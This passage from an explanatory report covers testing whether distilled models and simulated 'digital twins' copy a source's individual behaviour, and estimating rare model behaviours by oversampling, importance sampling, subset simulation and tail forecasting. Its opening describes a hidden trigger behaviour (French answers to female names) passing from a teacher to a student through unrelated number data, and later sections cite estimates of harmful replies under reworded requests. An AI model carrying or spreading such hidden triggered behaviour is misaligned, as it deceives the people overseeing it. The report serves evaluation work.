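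Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a conditional behavior from one model to another. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. A copy can therefore acquire part of a behavior even if its training data contain neither the trigger nor the response.

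Data written by the source are therefore never a safe substitute for data without its influence when training a control copy, however unrelated they look. The boiler company could easily make this mistake by training a control on the source's answers to billing questions and assuming that the control couldn't pick up the source's emergency habits.

### Choosing control copies

The best control for a claim is identical to the copy except for the information that the claim is about.

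| Control copy | What extra agreement in the actual copy rules out |
|---|---|
| Same design and starting weights, trained without the source | That similar models share the behavior anyway |
| Same distillation procedure, different source of similar accuracy | That learning from any competent source would produce it |
| Same procedure, uniform target | That softer training targets alone would produce it |
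| Same base model, trained on its own answers to the same prompts | That the base model or the choice of prompts would produce it |

For a simulated person, the counterpart is a model built from someone else's records. For an emulated fly, it could be a body driven by the wiring of another animal, such as the worm.

A tester can then proceed as follows:

1. State which behavior the copy is supposed to have taken from the source, and choose the controls that address the likeliest other explanations.
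2. Make several controls of each kind, because training runs vary. If the actual copy were no different from 19 controls, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of agreeing with the source more than all of them.
3. Run every system on the same items, and run the source a second time. The second run gives the retest ceiling, the highest agreement any copy could reach, given how far the source agrees with itself.
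4. Report agreement separately for items the source got right and items it got wrong.
5. Pick out the items on which the source differs from the controls, and measure agreement on them with new controls and a new run of the source.

Using 19 controls may be too expensive for large language models. With only two or three, the tester can report the range of the controls' results but shouldn't claim statistical significance from the copy's rank alone.

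Suppose the boiler company uses the same procedure to distill a control from another company's model, and runs it on the 4,000 conversations from the earlier comparison. The source solved 3,200 of the problems and failed 800.

| | Also solves, of 3,200 | Also fails, of 800 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control copy | 2,960 (92.5%) | 560 (70%) | 0.63 |
| Actual copy | 3,050 (95.3%) | 670 (83.8%) | 0.78 |
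| Source, second run | 3,100 (96.9%) | 700 (87.5%) | 0.84 |

Without other figures, the company could mistake the control's κ of 0.63 for strong evidence of copying. On the source's failures, the copy agrees with the source 13.8 points more often than the control does, and the largest possible difference is 17.5 points. Copying therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the control and the source. On the source's successes, the gap is only 4.4 points, so they are less informative.

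The fifth step needs new controls because the problems were selected using the old ones, which makes the old ones look too different from the source. The first control solved all 240 selected problems and the source failed them all, so their agreement is zero by construction. A second control might fail 60 of these problems, the copy 160, and another run of the source 190. The copy would then fail 100 more problems than the second control, whereas comparing it with the first control would give a difference of 160.

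If the copy does no better than the controls, the company may still find it usable, but has no reason to assume that the source's peculiarities carried over. If the controls reach the retest ceiling, the test can't detect copying. This could easily happen with gas emergencies, which a control may refer as reliably as the source does. The copy would meet its specification, but the company would need to test it on other items, where the source behaves unusually, to find out whether it resembles that source in particular.

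## Testing whether a simulated person answers like that individual

Companies and researchers simulate particular people by giving a language model information about a real person, such as an interview transcript or answers to earlier surveys, and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. The person is the source, and the prompted model, often sold as a "digital twin", is the copy. This is the best-measured case of idiosyncratic fidelity, because researchers can put the same questions to thousands of people. The other participants' answers serve the same purpose as control copies do for trained models. They show how well a simulation could score without any information about the individual.

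### The parts of an answer

Suppose three people answer three survey questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and answer them again a month later. The table gives the average of each person's two answers to each question.

| | Enjoys cooking | Supports a fuel tax | Trusts strangers | General tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 (+10) | 30 (−20) | 70 (+10) | +10 |
| Ben | 55 (−15) | 45 (+5) | 60 (+10) | 0 |
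| Cleo | 65 (+5) | 45 (+15) | 20 (−20) | −10 |
| Item mean | 70 | 40 | 50 | |

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. A person's general tendency is how much higher or lower they answer than other people across all the questions. The figures in parentheses are the person-by-item signal, which is specific to one person's response to one question. Ana's 30 on the fuel tax is the item mean of 40, plus Ana's general tendency of 10, minus 20 because Ana likes this tax much less than that tendency would suggest. The remaining part of an answer is noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. If Ana answered 34 the first time and 26 the second, the noise was +4 and −4. (In practice some noise would remain in an average of two answers, but the example ignores this.)

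A simulation that gives the item mean for everyone misses by 13.3 points on average, so its accuracy, defined as 100 minus the average error, is 86.7. Across the three questions, its answers correlate at 0.93 with Ana's, although it contains no information about Ana. A second simulation captures every difference between the three people but always answers 20 points too low, so its accuracy is only 80.

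Testers should therefore compare any simulation with the item-mean baseline, which predicts each answer from the average answer of the other participants. They also need a measure on which the baseline can't do well, such as the correlation across people between simulated and real answers, calculated separately for each question. The first simulation gives everyone the same answer, so it can't tell people apart. The second has a correlation of 1 on every question.

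### One group of people, two verdicts

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset made for building such simulations. A representative sample of 2,058 people in the US answered about 500 questions in four waves, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on judgment. The fourth wave repeated some earlier questions. Simulations built from these data were about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own earlier answers.

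Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favorable conclusion with the same pool of people. They invited the participants to 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and compared each person's answers with those of a simulation built from that person's earlier record.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
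|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person raised its accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no personal information. The full record improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the person they were meant to represent. Changing the model or its settings raised the average correlation to at most 0.232.

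### How much individuality the simulations miss

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain the disagreement. They reviewed 52 empirical studies that used simulated respondents and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported the item-mean baseline. Ahn and colleagues then calculated it for four public datasets, mostly using predictions the original researchers had released.

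| Dataset | Simulation's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Individual deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average human answer predicted individuals' answers more accurately than the simulation every time. In Twin-2K-500, the average reached 92.6% of retest accuracy and the simulation 89.0%, so the original figure of 88% gives no evidence that the simulations captured anything specific to individuals.

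To calculate the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the mean human answer to each question from every answer and prediction for that question. They pooled all person-question pairs and took the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations. A simulation that predicts only the mean answer to each question scores zero.

A low score could mean that people answer inconsistently, which would limit how well any simulation could do. Ahn and colleagues tested this with 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variance in individual deviations, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. The stable share is the retest ceiling for this measure. The simulation captured 5.3% of the variance, about 9% of that ceiling, so most of the variance it missed was stable.

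Of the 61.2 points of stable variance, 54.8 came from how individuals answered particular questions (the person-by-item signal) and 6.4 from their general tendencies. The simulation recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that signal, so it is detectable.

A person's earlier answers are noisy, so they predict that person's later answers less well than a perfect simulation would. The correlation between a person's two sets of deviations was 0.612, so one set explains about 37% (0.612²) of the variance in the other. A perfect simulation would predict only the stable part of the deviations and would explain 61.2% of the variance, which is the ceiling. Similarly, a copy that always turns right matches the 80/20 driver more often than the driver matches himself.

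The records contained more information than the simulations used. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, used the same records to explain 15.4% of the deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the 19 new studies. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question. How closely the record related to the question also made a large difference. On ten questions about support for policies, the simulation recovered person-by-item signal amounting to 13.4 points of the variance. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 points, although people's answers were almost as stable.

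Fine-tuning on human answers brought the spread of simulated answers closer to the human spread but did not make the simulations better copies of individuals. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the typical spread rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. A tester who checked only whether simulated people differed from one another as much as real people do would have seen the wider spread as an improvement.

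Most of these simulations used models that are now old, including GPT-3 for the election survey. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained no more than GPT-4.1 did, but nobody has run this analysis on the strongest current models. Of the 49 repeated questions, 21 came from experiments that showed different versions of a question to different people. A person's record may not predict their answers to such questions well.

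### Why other simulations did better

The most favorable evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study became well known for reporting that simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

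The table shows their new results beside those for Twin-2K-500. The last column shows how much of the gap between the impersonal baseline and the retest each simulation closed. For the General Social Survey, the baseline is the most common answer, because accuracy there means choosing exactly the same option as the person.

| | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
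| **General Social Survey** | | | |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants' retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |
| **Twin-2K-500** | | | |
| Item mean | 75.6 | 93% | 0% |
| Simulation from earlier answers | 72.7 | 89% | Below 0% |
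| Participants' retest | 81.6 | 100% | 100% |

A simulation's accuracy as a percentage of retest accuracy means little without the baseline's percentage. The interview simulation reached 87% of retest accuracy, which closed half the gap between its baseline and the retest. The Twin-2K-500 simulation reached 89% but did worse than its baseline.

The interview simulations contain information about individuals. Park and colleagues compared each simulation's answers with those of a generic simulation given no information about the person. The simulation built from demographics agreed with the generic one on 75% of answers and with the actual person on 61%. The simulation built from interview and survey data agreed with the generic one on 64% and with the actual person on 73%.

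The most likely reason for the difference is that the input was more relevant to the questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still directly answered about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The survey input included the participant's answers to other parts of the General Social Survey. Using a stronger model probably mattered less, because Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 69.0% with the same combined input.

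Two other studies fit this explanation. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that the personality-related part of a person's record predicted answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well as the full record. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, simulated 500 members of a long-running German household panel from hundreds of their answers. In their best setups, accuracy on 183 withheld questions reached 78.8%. The correlation across people reached 0.590, three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' studies. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household spending, where one fact about a person's life often constrains another.

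The same distinction applies to fine-tuned models, which need to be tested on new questions if they will be used to answer them. Park and colleagues raised Qwen's accuracy to 75.2% by training it on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. On a collection of social science experiments, Ahn and colleagues found that one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of deviations in the studies it was trained on but only 0.7% in new ones, where it did no better than an untuned model.

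Park and two of the other researchers have founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth researcher owns a share of it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the analysis afterwards. Other researchers still need to replicate the results, although the comparison with the most common answer is fair.

### Typical profiles and unusual people

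A simulation can do more than repeat the overall average and still miss the individual if it gives the typical answer for someone of that age, country and outlook. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this with 14,000 respondents to a European survey. They gave two models each respondent's attributes, including personal values, and estimated the average human answer for people with that profile. The models' answers correlated with this average at 0.59 and 0.55, but with the actual person's answers at only 0.28 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated with the average at 0.44, so the simulated answers were more typical of each profile than the real ones were.

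Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reproduce the human variation that the profile left unexplained. The variation between runs was only 12% as large. Larger variation would still have been random, whereas Ahn and colleagues found that much of the human variation is stable.

People with unusual traits are a harder test because the average is a bad guess for them. Suppose 90 out of 100 people score 3 on a five-point personality scale, five score 1 and five score 5. A simulation that always answers 3 has an average error of only 0.2 points, but it is wrong by 2 points for everyone at the extremes.

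In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with the models' answers without any posts and with values drawn from the general population's scores. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer samples of text did not reliably help. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often predicted scores near the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

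These are also older models, and Facebook posts may reveal little about some traits. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts. Of the models, GPT-4 most clearly turned the scores into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It was apparently better at acting out a described personality than at inferring one from posts. For any model, testers should report errors separately for people with low, middle and high scores.

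### When simulations are still useful

A researcher who only wants a group's average answer doesn't need simulations that match each individual, but simulated averages can also be inaccurate. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the simulated averages differed from the human ones by 0.35 standard deviations, which they calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people. Adding more simulations of the same kind would not help much, because they share the same bias.

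Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether simulated answers could replace those of some human participants in an experiment. The simulation reproduced the effect of wording well in one Twin-2K-500 experiment, where different wordings of the same choice shifted human answers by 0.76 standard deviations and simulated answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between simulated and human answers was 0.003, and the median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

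This correlation, ρ, determines how many participants the simulations can replace. At best, simulated answers reduce the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction ρ². If a study recruits only 90% of its planned participants, ρ² must exceed 0.1 to make up for the missing 10%, so ρ must be above about 0.32. The highest ρ in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26. In 500 simulated attempts at each experiment, the Twin-2K-500 simulations never made up for the missing participants.

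A sample of real answers can correct a simulation's average error. In a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, GPT-5.4's results deviated from the human results by an average of 26.5 points. Wang and colleagues used 500 human responses to reduce that to 3.7 points. The correction adds no information about who differs from the average.

A simulated population may match the human results on each question without containing people who answer like the real respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one. All six language models in their main comparison did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the human results for that question. Some stronger models and other settings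 matched or beat that program, but none did as well as a simple statistical model of how often pairs of answers occur together.

The most defensible uses of simulated people come before a human study. Suchecki and Florès consider simulations suitable for exploring ideas, pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad groups. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) recommends a related kind of simulated respondent for trying out new questions and rehearsing an analysis, but rules out using it to make decisions about real individuals. A mistake in a pretest does little harm, because real people answer the questions later.

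### Running the test

A tester who wants to know whether a simulation answers like a particular person can proceed as follows:

1. Collect retests. Ask a few hundred people the test questions twice, a few weeks apart, and keep these answers and close paraphrases of them out of the simulation's input. As with individual bioequivalence, a single measurement per person can't separate lasting individual differences from noise.
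2. Compare the simulation with the item-mean baseline on the same answers. Leave the person being predicted out of each mean. For questions with unordered options, use the most common answer.
3. Subtract the human item means from the answers and the predictions, and calculate the share of deviations explained. Also try subtracting the simulation's own item means from its predictions, which removes its average error on each question. In Peng and colleagues' studies, this raised the share only from 4.4% to 5.7%.
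4. Run the reassignment test, which gives each person's predictions to somebody else and repeats step 3. When Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times, the share fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036%, so the simulations had captured a little real information about individuals.
5. Divide the share of deviations explained by the stable share from the retests, and report the result as the share of the retest ceiling reached.

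The reassignment test can also show what kind of information the simulations contain. Suppose a polling firm finds a stable share of 60%, and its simulations explain 18% of deviations, or 30% of the ceiling. The firm then swaps predictions only among people of the same age, sex and party. If the simulations still explain 15% of deviations after the swap, they contain little information beyond those three facts. If they explain only 2%, most of their information is more personal.

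The firm should report results for each type of question, since good predictions on policy questions can hide a complete failure on other types. Answers from the same person are related, so it should calculate confidence intervals by resampling people rather than individual answers. It should also state in advance what share of the ceiling its intended use requires. A survey rehearsal may need none, while a service that offers to answer for a customer needs a high share on every subject it covers.

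### What surveys leave untested

Survey answers are a narrow sample of what a person does. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues compared recorded answers. They did not test whether a simulation could hold a conversation as the person, whether close acquaintances would accept it, or whether it would stay accurate over the years.

Actions seem harder to predict than opinions. In Park and colleagues' games for real money, simulations built from interviews and surveys predicted participants' choices with an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they were retested. Fine-tuned models reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. These games are artificial, and a test of everyday behavior would need records of what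 people bought, wrote or did after the simulation was built.

Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about memory, because a simulation can always pick one of the options. It would be better to ask for details of events that the person has written down but kept out of the simulation's input. The tester should count correct answers, admissions of ignorance and inventions separately. A faithful copy also must not know things that the person doesn't know. When models simulated different people in one of Zhang and Ma's experiments, three of them correctly answered that Africa has 54 countries 93% to nearly 100% of the time. Real participants would be very unlikely to be right that often.

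Change over time is largely unexplored. Zhang and Ma simulated people who had answered questions repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date or described current events. This made almost no difference for most models, and one model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the researchers told it about the date. Retests after two or four weeks set the ceiling for a copy of the person as they are now, but people's answers drift further over years. To test whether a simulation changes as its source does, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare how their answers change with how the simulation's answers change, again after subtracting the average change for everyone.

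## Measuring behaviors too rare for ordinary tests

The tests described so far work only if the behavior appears in the sample. The boiler company's source model makes an emergency referral in about 1 conversation in 10,000, so a random sample of 4,000 would probably contain none. The company can collect many more conversations, pick conversations in which referrals are more likely, or extrapolate from less rare cases. The second and third options need fewer conversations but rest on more assumptions.

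### What it means to see nothing

If a behavior has rate p, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no event in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behavior at least once. A stricter confidence level raises the constant above three. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided 99% interval, which gives an upper limit of 5.3 errors per million for language models that made no mistakes in a million trials.

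The company's specification allows the copy to miss at most 1 in 1,000 of the emergencies the source refers. To show that it meets this limit, by the rule of three, the copy has to handle 3,000 such emergencies without a miss, or about 4,750 if it misses one. At two emergencies a day, 3,000 would take four years to arrive. Running 300 emergencies ten times each can't replace 3,000 different ones, because a copy that misses an emergency because of how the emergency is worded will probably miss it in all ten runs.

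### Comparing two small rates

Seeing a behavior once gives little information about its rate. A count of k rare events has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 events. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million, which would need about a billion trials.

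To compare a copy with its source, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the ratio of their rates. The variance of a count of rare events is about equal to its mean, and a small change in k changes ln k by 1/k times as much. The variance of ln k is therefore about k/k² = 1/k. If source and copy have the same number of trials and show the behavior k_S and k_C times,

variance of ln(k_C / k_S) ≈ 1/k_C + 1/k_S

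Suppose the company will accept a copy whose referral rate is between half and twice the source's. The margin is then ln 2, or 0.693, in either direction. With TOST, an 80% chance of passing a copy whose true rate equals the source's requires

(1.645 + 1.282) × SE = 0.693, so SE = 0.237

Setting 2/k equal to 0.237² gives k ≈ 36. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, getting 36 events from each system takes 360,000 trials of each, or 18 days of the company's traffic. If the copy's true rate were 1.3 times the source's, the test would need about 590,000 trials of each.

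With 36 referrals from the source and 30 from the copy, the ratio is 0.83, with a 90% interval of 0.55 to 1.25, so the copy passes. With 25 from the copy, the interval starts at 0.45, so the copy fails.

These figures assume that the two systems receive separate samples of conversations or respond to unrelated triggers. If both receive the same conversations and mostly respond to the same ones, chance variation in which emergencies appear affects both counts equally. With b events from the source alone and c from the copy alone, the variance becomes (b + c)/(k_S × k_C). If the source and copy each refer 36 customers, and 30 of them are the same, the variance is a sixth of that for separate samples. The company can't know in advance how many triggers the systems share, so it should still plan for 360,000 trials.

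The most realistic trials come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They used the new replies to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to a fixed bias in their procedure, and report that differences between the replay and real service caused more error than changes in what users wrote. This bias matters when testing a copy, because its rates should barely differ from its source's. The company should replay the conversations through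 both systems instead of comparing a replayed copy with the source's record in service, because a bias that affects both replays equally will cancel.

### Oversampling likely triggers

If a tester runs likely triggers more often than they normally occur, the same number of trials produces more instances of the rare behavior. The tester then weights the results to correct for this oversampling.

For example, suppose a word filter flags the 1% of conversations that mention a smell, an alarm or dizziness. The company runs the source on 10,000 flagged conversations and 30,000 others. The source refers 95 of the flagged customers and none of the rest, so the estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 95/10,000, or 0.95 in 10,000. But by the rule of three, the unflagged conversations could have a referral rate of up to 1 in 10,000. Because they make up 99% of traffic, they could contain as many referrals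 as the flagged ones.

How much this saves depends mainly on how many of the events the filter catches. Let w be the share of conversations that it flags and f the share of events that it catches. If the tester divides the trials between the two groups in the way that minimizes the variance, the number needed falls to this fraction of the original:

(√(w × f) + √((1 − w) × (1 − f)))²

| Share of referrals the filter catches | Trials needed to match 360,000 direct ones | Saving |
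|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,600 | 100-fold |
| 99% | 14,300 | 25-fold |
| 95% | 36,900 | 10-fold |
| 50% | 216,000 | 1.7-fold |

A filter that misses one referral in 20 loses nine tenths of the possible saving. To find out what a filter misses, testers have to search the unflagged conversations for rare events, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues automated the choice of what to oversample. They used school math problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. A model answered each version several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure. They drew versions at random, noted which values appeared in the failures, drew those values more often, and repeated this ten times. They always mixed in some versions from the original distribution, which keeps any single result from getting an enormous weight.

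The method works because failures cluster. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The savings ranged from nothing to 156-fold, with both extremes coming from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method saved nothing on a problem where the model's failures were neither rare (2.6% of the time) nor concentrated. The 156-fold saving required a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes random slips and leaves systematic errors. With 4 answers, the saving on that problem was at most 1.3-fold. Customers' messages don't come from templates, so the company should expect a saving much smaller than 156-fold.

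### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to inputs that don't fall into a few groups. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the stated input distribution, and q(x) its probability in a second distribution that the tester has built to contain more triggers. The tester draws n inputs from q and calculates

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum includes only the inputs that produced the behavior. The estimate is right on average, provided that q gives every trigger some chance of appearing.

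Suppose 1 message in 1,000 contains the word "hissing", and the tester raises this to 1 in 2. Each message with the word then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each message without it has a weight of about 2. If 50 of 1,000 messages trigger the behavior and all 50 contain the word, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If one message without the word also triggered the behavior, the estimate would be 21 times as high. An importance sampling estimate can therefore look stable for a long time and still be far too low.

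Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways of building q. The first uses the model's gradients to calculate how much each possible input token raises the logit of the rare output, and makes the helpful tokens more likely at each position. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the rare output a high logit. It can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

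The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial text. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as its top prediction. In a count over 4.3 billion random inputs, the selected tokens were the top prediction between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so direct sampling would rarely have produced the event.

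The table converts their results for the four-layer model into typical errors (the root mean square error on a logarithmic scale).

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | Factor of 14 |
| Extrapolating from the model's internal activations | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling with gradients | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling with a random walk | Factor of 5 |

An error of a factor of 5 is good for such rare events, but too large for a margin of a factor of 2. These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, and a tester with a new behavior would not know any true rates. The experiment also covered only single tokens and text whose tokens were independent of each other.

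Importance sampling also fails if the search can't find any triggers. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input into a code called a cryptographic hash. It would be easy to calculate how often a particular code appears, but practically impossible to find an input that produces it.

Some behaviors are rare because the same input produces them in only a few of many runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

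To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they changed the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common. They then sampled replies from the altered model and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that an estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of the estimates for others. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. A tester who compares source and copy on a single wording of an emergency could therefore get a very misleading ratio. The comparison should cover many wordings and report how much the ratio varies between them.

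### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one reply in ten is long, and one in ten of the long replies is very long, then one reply in a hundred is very long. Engineers developed the method to estimate small failure probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models under the name RareTrap. RareTrap needs only prompts and replies, so it works on models that a company offers as an online service.

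One of their tests estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, would produce 20,000 tokens or more in response to a random prompt:

1. They drew 1,000 prompts and ran the model on them. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the new reply also had at least 878 tokens. This gave a second set of 1,000 prompts, in which the longest tenth of the replies reached 1,719 tokens.
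3. They did the same with the new top tenth. In the third set, the longest tenth of the replies reached 8,118 tokens.
4. In the fourth set, about 335 of the 1,000 replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is the product of the four shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 replies, because each later set reused 100 prompts from the one before. With direct sampling, the tester would expect to see the event about once in that many replies. If all the prompts in a set were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 replies to match it. In practice the method saves fewer replies than this, because the prompts in a set descend from the same 100 and resemble one another.

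Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four settings, with five runs in each. In each setting, the average of the five runs was inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim that RareTrap is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they could check.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the rare event. Reply length is such a score, but an emergency referral either happens or doesn't. The company could instead score each conversation by the probability that the model assigns to a standard referral sentence. This would help only if slightly more alarming conversations raise that probability slightly. If one particular phrase triggers the behavior, conversations with intermediate scores may be no closer to triggering it.

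### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

The third approach predicts what will happen over many more inputs than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measure the probability, however small, that each query in a test set produces the behavior, then examine how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

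Suppose Q(n) is the probability of a behavior that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. For example, if the tenth-largest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1 in a million and the largest is 1 in 10,000, these values estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000). Between them, −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, so we forecast that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in n.

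| Number of queries | −ln Q | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten largest values instead of using two points. They tested the method on Anthropic models, with queries asking how to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fit a curve to all the probabilities.

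Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one fixed sentence, because that probability can be calculated exactly with little computation. A smaller test sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a key term. In three quarters of cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the largest probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten largest values already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Errors of a factor of ten are too large to show whether a copy matches its source to within a factor of two. The forecasts are more useful as a warning. If the copy's forecast rises much more steeply than the source's on the same queries, the tester has good reason to run direct trials.

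### How to judge an estimator

Before relying on an indirect method, a tester should check it on known rates, and the result of that check depends on how the tester scores the errors. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reexamined the benchmark that Wu and Hilton created and found three problems.

One is that importance sampling often finds no triggers for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. The score that Wu and Hilton mainly used is

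r − ln r − 1, where r = true rate / estimated rate

One score used for these estimates can't handle a zero, so it needs an adjustment formula. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores that instead give a zero estimate a large but finite penalty.

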